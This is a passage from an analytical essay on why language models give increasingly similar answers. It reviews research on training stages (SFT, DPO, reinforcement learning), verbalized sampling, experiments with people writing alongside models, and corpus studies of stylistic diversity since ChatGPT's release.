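GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that such concentrated optima are typical under common settings. When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward decide the result. When all correct answers earn equal rewards, a correct answer that was rare at the start stays rare, and adjusting β can't change that. In these cases, a training algorithm that works perfectly still reduces variety, though developers often treat that loss as a failure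 of the algorithm. GX-Chen and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards to give every high-scoring answer a substantial probability improved both variety and performance in language models.

For leaderboards, this mechanism matters more than typicality bias because it can make initially different models more similar. In the earlier example, one model favors the river and the other favors the thief. If both companies use a reward that favors the weaver by 0.2, with a β of 0.1, the chance of a match rises from 34 to 48 percent. Shared votes could supply such a reward, but only if voters consistently prefer one particular idea, or the reward models trained on their votes consistently score one higher.

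The usual word for this narrowing, "collapse", also overstates it. Rare answers become rarer but remain possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimum still gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce.

### Getting the variety back

The surviving answers are easy to reach. Zhang and colleagues recommend verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model that always gives its most likely response will tell the same joke every time it is asked for one, but its most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes.

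In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by embedding distance. People also rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), giving an average of 1.83 to jokes requested one at a time and 3.01 to those from verbalized sampling. However, jokes from a plain request for five scored 2.93, so asking for probabilities added little. It added more for poems, which scored 1.90 when requested one at a time, 2.07 from a plain request for five and 2.39 from verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did no better than asking a model for all the answers it could give.

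In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show the same gap with random choices. They asked GPT-4o to choose A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and it chose A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave the right proportions. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it said 42 in 78 percent of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it said 37 in 52 percent.

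These results suggest that training changes which answer a model gives by default and leaves much of its knowledge of the alternatives intact. They don't show which stage of training is responsible.

### Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 after each stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (August 2026), Fortier, Chen and West looked for that stage. They gave 100 Infinity-Chat prompts to two sizes each of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, which go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. After every stage, they collected 50 answers per prompt and measured the average cosine similarity between a model's answers.

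| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The researchers conclude that convergence is already strong after SFT, before any preference training, and that later stages add only modestly to it. Prompts that produced the most uniform answers after one stage nearly always did so after the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99, which supports their conclusion. Preference training seems to have raised similarity broadly across prompts without creating new favored answers for particular ones.

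The conclusion fits OLMo 3 better than Tülu 3, where DPO added 0.09 to 0.10. That increase is large on this scale, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request have a median similarity of about 0.70 even when their ideas differ. OLMo 3 7B was 0.09 above that baseline by the end of SFT and eventually 0.13 above it, while Tülu 3 8B was less than 0.01 above it by the end of SFT and eventually 0.11. The comparison is rough because the 0.70 comes from other models' answers to a small selection of requests. Even so, the same table can support opposite conclusions about Tülu 3, depending on the null baseline.

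The table also omits the base models, which don't reliably follow instructions and so couldn't be tested on the same prompts. High similarity after SFT could therefore have come from SFT or from the base model.

In the sample answers, the main idea was usually in place after SFT, while bold text and other formatting became more common after reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't count how often this happened, but we would expect a late rise in formatting if preferences mainly affect presentation.

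### One river and one sandwich

To separate the two explanations, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B themselves. They used 950 ordinary examples without metaphors and 30 that taught the format "[topic] is a [something]". None of the 30 concerned the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons they expected. The model still produced some comparisons more often than others, such as a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia and a shadow for doubt. On average, the most common comparison accounted for 39 percent of the metaphors about a topic.

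They then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again from the start. When the added example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison's average share rose to 69 percent. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison appeared in only 1 to 12 percent of answers. The model did not pick up implausible comparisons. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", it never compared time to a sandwich, and 48 percent of its metaphors used the river.

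The researchers' own follow-up shows that fine-tuning can introduce new preferences, despite their conclusion that it can only strengthen those a model already has. When they repeated an implausible metaphor about time five to seven times in the training data, the model learned it. Seven copies are less than 1 percent of about a thousand examples, although the model went through the data 14 times. A company's fine-tuning data contains many more examples and could easily repeat a stock phrase often enough to teach a new habit. The experiment also shows that a familiar idea needs much less repetition than a strange one, so an ordinary mix of examples will mostly reinforce what the base model already prefers.

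### Favorites in base models

Fortier and colleagues also found favorite metaphors in base models with no fine-tuning. When they had Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the comparisons were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same sentence, 87 percent of Llama's answers compared time to a river, while 85 percent of OLMo's and 76 percent of Qwen's compared it to a thief. A few words in an assistant's voice were enough to produce the kind of narrowing that people usually attribute to training.

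The base model can give many different answers, but how many of them appear depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers first showed it a few well-worn metaphors, 82 percent of its metaphors about time compared it to a river. With less conventional examples, only 27 percent did, and no other comparison became as common as the river had been. Assistant-like text may evoke conventional answers partly because base models have read so much text by earlier chatbots. The researchers suggest this is one reason Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other models.

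The three base models shared a favorite metaphor for doubt (a shadow) and for language (a bridge), but differed on nostalgia, hope and time (a river or a thief). The finished models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined used the river for time in 90 percent of cases. OLMo 3 7B, whose base version prefers the thief, compares time to a river in the published sample answers from all three later stages. One answer per stage is weak evidence, but it suggests that the tendency to have a favorite comes from the base model, while later training helps make that favorite the same across models.

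### Liu's case against preference optimization

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) reaches a different conclusion about where variety disappears. Liu tested Zephyr, whose base and SFT versions are public, and Tülu 3 8B. Liu asked each model 200 factual questions, ten times per question, and grouped answers that shared enough two-letter sequences. The main measure is the share of questions for which all ten answers fall into one group.

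| Model and measure | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, questions with one group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr, average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 8B, questions with one group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

(The last column for Tülu 3 also includes reinforcement learning on checkable answers.)

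The data show that preference training can narrow answers, but not that it is the main cause. Liu concludes from the first row that DPO causes the collapse and that SFT largely preserves variety, but the difference between 1.5 and 4.0 percent is five questions out of 200. SFT and DPO reduced the average number of groups by almost the same amount, 0.65 and 0.62. In Tülu 3, SFT reduced the variety and the later stages restored most of it.

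The loss was largest in Qwen3-14B. Its base version gave a single group of answers for 1 percent of questions, and its finished version did so for 28.5 percent. Alibaba hasn't published the versions in between, so we can't tell from this model which stage caused the loss.

### Elias in the lighthouse

In stories, the similarity appears to come from post-training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute write 20,000 stories in response to prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

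The words were almost as rare in OLMo 3's pretraining data as in the novels. The researchers then searched 78,958 stories in the data for OLMo 3's later training stages and found at least one of the 11 words in 3,053 of them. The share of stories with at least one of the words rose from 3.0 percent in the SFT data to 8.0 percent in the DPO data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. This increase in the stock story points toward the preference stages as the source of the similarity.

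Frequency alone can't explain the result, as Hamilton and Mimno acknowledge, since a model that copied its training data would use these words in about 4 percent of its stories. Typicality bias doesn't explain it easily either, because raising probabilities to a power favors what is already most common. Perhaps most of the training stories answer detailed requests, often for fan fiction with existing characters, and Elias is far more common than 4 percent among stories that answer a bare "Write a story". Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possibility, that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves harmless stories about lighthouse keepers.

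Their count for the DPO data also includes only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, preference training did not teach the model to favor lighthouses. Comparing the preferred and rejected stories would be a simple test of whether the preference data rewards this kind of story.

Removing individual words doesn't solve the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, analyzed 44,782 stories by 20 models and found that banning the most common names led models to repeat others, many of them invented. The models evidently knew many more names, because repetition fell by 89 percent on average when a model wrote the story with blanks and then proposed several sets of names with probabilities.

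### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how similarity is measured. Liu's method compares spelling, while Fortier and colleagues' embeddings compare meaning. In Tülu 3 8B, the later stages made answers slightly more varied in spelling on Liu's questions but much more similar by embedding on the Infinity-Chat prompts. A model that learns to express one idea in many ways would produce both results. When Liu applied both kinds of measure to the same answers from Qwen3-14B, the answers fell into a single group for 40 percent of questions by spelling and 79 percent by embedding. Answer length also affects the results. In a smaller test, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share of single-group questions from 32 to 8 percent.

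The tasks also differ. One of Liu's questions is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and the finished model answered ten times that they pass through harmlessly. A base model that gives ten different answers is more varied but probably less accurate. Preference training can improve factual answers by making them consistent but affect stories differently. Jain and colleagues counted only differences that matter for the task, and found that further preference training of a finished Llama model didn't reduce variety and sometimes increased it. But their model had already gone through every training stage, so most of the narrowing may have happened earlier.

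Other studies place the change at different stages. Jang and colleagues measured how far OLMo 2's choices were from the random ones they requested, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so SFT and DPO contributed about equally. Further pretraining didn't have this effect on Qwen2.5. A version that Alibaba trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, was no worse than the base model at making random choices.

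Parikh provides the most direct evidence about similarity between models, from giving the one-word prompts to intermediate versions of models from three training pipelines. SFT moved their answers the most toward those of other companies' models, and later stages changed little. One-word answers avoid the problems with embeddings and spelling, but they don't show how models write a paragraph. According to a summary by Skobelev and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage that loses the most diversity differs between model families. That is probably the best answer available, since developers use different data and settings at every stage.

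### How much a different leaderboard could change

A leaderboard that stopped rewarding familiar answers could directly undo only the similarity that preference training adds. In the models that Fortier and colleagues tested, DPO raised the average similarity by about 0.03 in OLMo 3 and 0.09 in Tülu 3. These figures are upper limits on a leaderboard's direct effect through DPO, because developers also take preferences from sources unrelated to arenas and would keep using DPO under a new leaderboard. The effect would probably be smaller for one-word answers, where SFT accounts for most of the agreement. Most models would still name the oak and compare time to a river. The leaderboard should have more effect on bold text and other formatting, which arrive later in training.

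Leaderboards may also influence models indirectly, through the SFT data. About three quarters of the stories in OLMo 3's later training data come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, or from datasets derived from it. Training on this data teaches a new model to imitate an older one that has already gone through preference training. Similarity that appears after SFT can therefore include effects of the older model's preference training. Some of these effects may also have entered during pretraining, through chatbot text on the web. If so, a change in what leaderboards reward would take several generations of models to have its full effect. No one has measured how much of the similarity is inherited in this way.

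Developers can already reduce this similarity by fine-tuning models on human answers. Skobelev and colleagues did this with four small models, using people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, answers from three of the models repeated 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human answers did. With enough human examples, all four models came close to the human level. Similarity that arises in pretraining is therefore not permanent, but removing it takes suitable data and a reason to use it, and current leaderboards don't give developers that reason.

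## Experiments in which people write with a model

People who write with a model can reject its suggestions, reword them, or use it only to look things up. Similar models will therefore make people's writing more alike only if enough of the models' text or ideas end up in it. Researchers test this by having people write with and without a model and measuring how similar the texts in each group are to one another.

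### The same writers with GPT-3 and InstructGPT

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports one of the oldest of these experiments and the one closest to the question about leaderboards. Between March and July 2023, Padmakumar and He compared two writing assistants from OpenAI, the base model GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which OpenAI had also tuned on human feedback.

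The researchers hired 38 American freelancers with experience in writing or copyediting. The freelancers wrote opinion essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, in random order and on three different topics. They wrote 300 essays in total, ten for each combination of topic and setting.

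When a writer pressed the tab key, the assistant offered five short continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. They used the GPT-3 and InstructGPT assistants almost equally, asking about nine times per essay and accepting a suggestion about 70 percent of the time. In the finished essays, GPT-3 had written 36 percent of the characters and InstructGPT 32 percent.

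To compare arguments as well as wording, the researchers had another language model reduce each essay to a list of key points, usually about seven. They measured how much each essay overlapped with the other nine on the same topic in the same setting. Their measures included Rouge-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between, and BertScore, which compares embeddings. Both run from 0 to 1.

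| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of key points (Rouge-L) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Overlap of whole essays (Rouge-L) | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Similarity of whole essays (BertScore) | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.632 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Key points overlapped 8 percent more in essays written with InstructGPT than in unaided essays, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-3, the overlap was less than 3 percent higher, which could be due to chance. In the last row, two key points count as the same if their wording is close enough. About 6 percent of the points in the unaided essays were repeats, compared with 12 percent in those written with InstructGPT. A stricter or looser definition changes the percentages but not the order of the three settings.

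Some of this sameness is harmless, because many of the phrases that recur with InstructGPT restate the essay question. For example, "selfish to pursue risky sports" appears 11 times in answer to a question about whether pursuing such sports is selfish. The most common phrases in the unaided essays include more all-purpose ones, such as "but on the other hand".

The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike because of the text the model supplied. The five continuations InstructGPT offered at a time had an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3's. In the passages people typed themselves, common five-word phrases recurred about as often as in unaided essays, so there was no sign that people had begun to imitate the model.

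If that is generally true, the effect should grow quickly as people hand over more of the writing. When a model writes a third of every essay, two passages picked at random from different essays will both be the model's about 11 percent of the time. When it writes two thirds, that rises to 44 percent. An 8 percent increase in overlap may therefore understate the effect when a model does most of the writing. Padmakumar and He found only a weak correlation between InstructGPT's share of an essay and the essay's similarity to others, but most shares were between 20 and 50 percent, which is too narrow a range for a good test.

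### How well the experiment isolates tuning

The writers, topics, interface and randomness settings were the same for both assistants, and people accepted similar amounts of text from each. The presence of suggestions alone therefore can't explain why the essays were more alike with InstructGPT. The experiment is unusually relevant to leaderboards because they can influence tuning more easily than pretraining. If GPT-3 had made the essays just as similar, changing what developers reward would do little to make essays more varied.

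But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization. OpenAI's tuning also included supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for much of the similarity in some newer models. Padmakumar and He don't establish that the two assistants were built from the same base model, so their pretraining may differ too. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT on the judgments of people it hired, not on arena votes. The experiment is evidence that this general kind of tuning can make writers' texts more alike, but it didn't test the effect of a leaderboard.

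GPT-3 may also have had a small effect that the experiment couldn't detect. On all four measures in the table, its essays were about a fifth to a third of the way from the unaided essays to those written with InstructGPT. They were the least varied by one count, the number of different sequences of five parts of speech (such as noun, verb, article, adjective, noun). They contained 2,338, compared with 2,423 in the unaided essays and 2,414 in those written with InstructGPT. The significance tests also somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat the essays as independent although most writers contributed several.

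Researchers could now run a better-controlled version of this experiment with the intermediate models of Tülu 3 or OLMo 3. Comparing essays that people wrote with the same model after each stage of its training would show how much each stage adds to the similarity between writers.

### Better stories that are more alike

InstructGPT seemed to influence only the text it supplied, but a model can also influence what people write in their own words. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. About a third worked alone. Another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. The website blocked copying and pasting, so the writers had to type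 every sentence themselves. Of those who could ask for an idea, 88 percent did.

Another 600 people then rated the stories. They rated stories written with one idea 5.4 percent more novel than unaided stories, and those written with up to five ideas 8.1 percent more novel. Ratings for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story seemed, were 3.7 and 9.0 percent higher. The least creative writers, according to a test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible, gained the most. Readers found the stories they wrote with up to five ideas as much as 26.6 percent better written. The most creative writers gained almost nothing.

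The stories also became more alike. The researchers measured the cosine similarity, multiplied by 100, between each story and the average of the others in its group. It was 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 points higher with up to five. These increases equal 11 and 9 percent of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. This comparison is rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

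Readers therefore found the stories more novel even as the stories became more alike. They judged one text at a time, like the reader who scored the letters to the town council, and each saw only six stories, two on each topic. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using the model's ideas but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

Offering writers more ideas did little to restore variety, perhaps because GPT-4 received the same bare request for a plot summary each time. Writers who could describe what they wanted might have received more distinctive ideas. The experiment also had no group that received plot summaries written by other people. Starting from any short summary may make stories more alike, and a comparison with that group would have shown whether GPT-4's summaries had a larger effect.

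### Which step the person does

People saw GPT-4's ideas before they had written anything, whereas InstructGPT's suggestions continued text that people had already begun. This difference in timing may explain why only the GPT-4 study found that the model influenced the sentences people wrote themselves. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether it matters which part of the work a person does.

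Each story in their experiment went through six steps: a plan, a draft, a review, a revision, a second review and a second revision. In some groups, either a different person did each step or GPT-4 Turbo did all six. In the others, people did one kind of step and the model did the rest. The researchers aimed for 24 stories per group, six for each of four writing prompts, and 333 people took part. Other participants rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. The diversity score is one minus the average embedding similarity between stories on the same prompt.

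Stories by people alone scored 0.53 for diversity and 4.35 for creativity, while those by the model alone scored 0.19 and 5.10. Two of the model's stories had the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. The table shows the diversity of the final stories in the mixed groups.

| What people did | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 0.21 |
| Drafted | 0.28 |
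| Planned | 0.36 |
| Revised | 0.40 |

Stories from all four groups were less diverse than those people wrote alone. When people reviewed the model's draft, the stories were not reliably more diverse than those the model wrote alone, because the model made the revisions and mostly reworded and elaborated the draft. Li and colleagues note that people often use models this way, making a brief request and then commenting on the result. People contribute much more variety by bringing a plan than by commenting on the model's draft.

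The researchers recommend planning because they think it adds diversity without lowering creativity, while revising lowers creativity. The evidence is stronger for the claim about planning than for the claim about revising. Stories that people revised had the lowest average creativity of the mixed groups, at 4.54, but none of the mixed groups differed reliably from one another or from the model alone after correction for multiple comparisons.

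The model also gradually reduced the diversity that people had added. Between the draft and the final version, diversity fell by 0.04 when people had written the plan and by 0.08 when they had written the draft. But it fell by 0.11 when people did every step themselves, so some of the loss probably comes from ordinary editing. In one case, a draft about a young man sleeping on a bench had strayed from the prompt, and the next person rewrote the scene as an AI's first experience of consciousness. The change brought the story closer to what others had written and raised its creativity rating from 3.75 to 5.75.

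Two of the researchers' choices may have widened the gap in diversity between people's stories and the model's. They used a low randomness setting, although the model's stories were still less diverse than people's when they repeated the test with a higher one. They also removed several participants' stories about a dragon and a world without pain, because the same off-topic plot kept appearing and they suspected it came from an outside source. That was a reasonable precaution, but removing similar stories also makes people's writing look more diverse.

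### When people choose how much to delegate

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, as people do outside an experiment. In the second group, 28 people had the model write less than 40 percent of their essay, including 12 who refused to let it write any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

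On a two-dimensional plot of embeddings, the heavy users' essays form a tight cluster away from the unaided ones, while the light users' essays are spread out much like the unaided ones. We would expect this if essays become more alike as the model writes more of the text. But the plot alone is weak evidence, because such plots can mislead, as the supposed weaver cluster in *Artificial Hivemind* did.

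Heavy users also took a neutral position 69 percent more often than people who wrote alone. The model may not have caused this, because heavy users chose to rely on it. People without a firm opinion about money may be more likely both to delegate an essay and to avoid taking sides. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with the 45 who didn't would remove this problem, but it would dilute the effect of heavy use.

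Compared with people who wrote alone, the heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. If that is typical, people may keep using a model even if they notice that it makes them sound less like themselves.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays about self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the essays' embeddings only slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions changed them more and mostly in one direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. In one such edit, Claude reversed the argument by changing "the perks do not outweigh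 the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

Models from three companies shifted the essays in the same direction, so a class using different assistants would still have lost variety. But the test only shows what would happen if writers accepted every change. The students had no chance to reject edits, and they would surely have objected to some.

### Indian writers and Western styles

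Convergence doesn't affect all writers equally if one group's style becomes the common one. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 people from India and 58 from the United States completed four short writing tasks in English. They described their favorite food, celebrity and holiday, and wrote to a boss to ask for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans got suggestions from GPT-4o for how to continue whenever they paused.

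With the model's suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Their preferences shifted toward Western items, such as foods, and they described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might. The suggestions improved the Americans' efficiency more than the Indians', even though the Indian participants gave up more of their usual style.

An average similarity score would not show this asymmetry, because the texts could have become just as similar overall if Indian and American writers had moved equally toward each other's style.

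The participants also had less control than someone using a chatbot, because they couldn't ask autocomplete for a different style. Because the experiment used only one model, we can't tell whether the Western style came from pretraining or from tuning. Sourati and colleagues argue that dominant languages and viewpoints are overrepresented in training text. If they are right, at least part of the style probably came from pretraining, in which case a new leaderboard would not be enough to remove it.

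### The average effect in 19 studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working without it. It found a small but statistically significant loss of collective diversity that publication bias didn't explain. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, meaning that the average similarity is about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI.

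Suppose we pick one work made with AI and one made without it, and measure how similar each is to the others in its own group. If these similarity scores follow a normal distribution, the work made with AI will score higher about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI had no effect. The difference would be hard to notice in a handful of texts, but it could matter when hundreds of millions of people use similar models.

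The homogenizing effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). A defined problem has fewer plausible solutions, so people may rely more on the model's most predictable suggestions.

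The essays written with GPT-3 showed no significant increase in overlap. Padmakumar and He also cite a 2022 study by Lee, Liang and Yang that found people used a more diverse vocabulary when they wrote with GPT-3, though this doesn't show that writers differed more from one another. Both results involve GPT-3, which fits the idea that tuning is part of the problem.

The average effect may not apply to how people write today, because in the experiments by Padmakumar and He, Doshi and Hauser, and Agarwal and colleagues, everyone who received suggestions in a given setting got them from the same model. This probably exaggerates the loss of variety compared with a public that uses several models, though not by much if those models give similar answers. None of the experiments gave different writers assistants from different companies, which would be the most direct way to measure how much variety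 different models preserve.

The tasks were also short, and the participants were paid to do them. Doshi and Hauser suggest that a three-sentence idea might have less influence on a longer story. People who care about a text may also accept fewer suggestions, though much everyday writing, such as an email asking for leave, is neither long nor personal. The writing assistants in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models write better, so people may let them write more, which could reduce variety more than the experiments found.

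### After people stop using the model

The loss of diversity would be temporary if people returned to their own habits after they stopped using the assistant. De Rooij and Biskjaer looked separately at studies that gave people a new creative task after they had worked with a model. Their results suggest that the similarity carried over, but Dolan reports that this finding rests on a small group of studies and that the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

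Even if the similarity carries over, it may not last. People may remember the ideas a model recently gave them and use them again. That effect would fade, whereas a change in how people look for ideas might not. Padmakumar and He's results are a reason to doubt that such a change happens quickly, because the text people typed themselves kept its variety even while InstructGPT was available. But they studied only single writing sessions and acknowledge that repeated use could have a different effect.

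In a better test, people would write with an assistant for several months, stop using it, and then write essays on new topics weeks later. If their essays were more alike than those of a control group that had never used the assistant, remembered suggestions would be unlikely to explain the similarity. Giving different groups different models would also show whether people had picked up the habits of a particular model or had only become more conventional.

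## Changes in published writing since ChatGPT

In laboratory experiments, people write short texts on assigned topics. To find out whether writing has also become more alike outside the lab, researchers compare large collections of texts from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, uses more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. The first of its three studies tracks real texts over time and tests what happens when models rewrite older ones. The other two examine how much rewritten texts still reveal about their writers.

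### Three ways a collection of texts can change

A newspaper's prose might become more uniform because models write some of the articles, because reporters have models edit their drafts, or because reporters have picked up the models' style and use it unaided. Only the third change would last if reporters stopped using models. Trott, in *Language models and language change*, similarly separates a change in people's own sense of language from an increase in the machine text they encounter. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that written texts alone can't show whether a writer used a model or had picked up its habits.

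Writers have used language models on enough published text to affect averages. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) cites estimates that writers used a model on at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and that 22 percent of the content in computer science papers was model-modified by September 2024.

With shares like these, a collection can become more uniform even if nobody changes how they write. Suppose human texts' scores on some feature have a variance of 1, and machine texts' scores have the same average but a variance of 0.5. If machines write 40 percent of the texts, the collection's variance is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But if the two averages differ by 1, the gap adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 1² = 0.24, and the total rises to 1.04. A change in the collection's variance therefore doesn't show whether people have changed how they write.

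### Stories, local news and abstracts

To look for a trend, Sourati and colleagues collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. All three collections start in January 2018. The researchers scored each text's complexity on five features, including its type-token ratio (the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words), the entropy of its vocabulary, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated how much the scores varied from text to text. This variance measures diversity of style but not of ideas.

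They then fitted this formula to the monthly figures:

variance = b₀ + b₁ × Time + b₂ × ONSET + b₃ × POST

Time increases throughout the period, ONSET switches from 0 to 1 when ChatGPT appears, and POST is the time since then. The coefficient b₁ measures the trend before ChatGPT, b₂ measures any jump at its release, and b₃ measures any change in slope afterwards. The formula subtracts the earlier trend correctly only if that trend was linear.

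| Texts | Slope before ChatGPT | Jump at release | Change in slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 |
| Local news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 |

After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three collections. The researchers also describe an immediate shock, but only local news had a statistically significant sudden drop. The news articles end in November 2023, so their slope after the release is based on 12 months of data, and it is barely significant. Among the abstracts, variance was already falling before ChatGPT and then fell almost three times as fast.

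To link the decline to the use of models, the researchers used Binoculars, a detector that flags unusually predictable prose, to estimate the share of machine-written texts each month. They then used a Granger test to check whether past shares of machine text improved a forecast of the variance based on its own past values. It did for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the Reddit stories (p = 0.002), but not for local news (p = 0.114).

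The Reddit result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Its forecast uses the previous 20 months of both series, so the researchers had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 months of data. ChatGPT was available in only 24 of those months. A Granger test also can't rule out that something else, such as an influx of new contributors, affected both the share of machine text and the variance.

The average complexity of the texts rose while the variance fell. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, wrongly reports that heavier use of models reduced the complexity of language. Part of the decline in variance may reflect text length, because type-token ratios depend on length and would differ less if texts became more equal in length.

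The trend covers all the texts in each collection, so it can't show whether people who wrote without a model also began to write more alike. Removing the texts that Binoculars flags would be a useful but incomplete check, because researchers haven't systematically tested how accurately it classifies texts that people and models wrote together.

### The same texts after rewriting

The rewriting experiment isolates the effect of editing. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B revise 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT, using neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They compared each set of texts with its rewritten version, so a change in who was writing or what they wrote about can't explain the result.

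The researchers report that rewriting reduced the variance of complexity by a statistically significant 21 to 50 percent. Their detailed results for two of the 12 requests are a little less consistent. Across 12 combinations of model, request and type of text, variance fell significantly in ten, by between 18 and about 50 percent, and fell in another, but not significantly. In the last, where Llama improved the grammar of the abstracts, variance rose by 23 percent.

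These figures don't show how much real writing has changed. If writers had a model revise a fifth of all texts, and revision cut the variance among those texts by 30 percent without changing their average, the variance of the whole collection would fall by only 6 percent. In the experiment, one model also revised every text in a set and the researchers kept all its changes, while real writers use different models and reject some edits.

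Sourati and colleagues conclude that rewriting keeps the content of a text while flattening its style. In 87 percent of cases, the embeddings of the original and the revision had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs and rated their similarity in meaning 2.97 out of 3 on average. But changing a few words can reverse an argument, as one of Claude's grammar corrections did in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, so two texts with very similar embeddings can still make opposing arguments.

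Abdulhai and colleagues also found differences in content outside the laboratory. At a recent major AI conference, 21 percent of the peer reviews were AI-generated. These reviews put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research, and their scores were a point higher on average. Some of that gap may come from the reviewers, since people who delegate a review may judge papers differently anyway. Still, models may affect which qualities a field rewards as well as how its members write.

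### Cues to the writer

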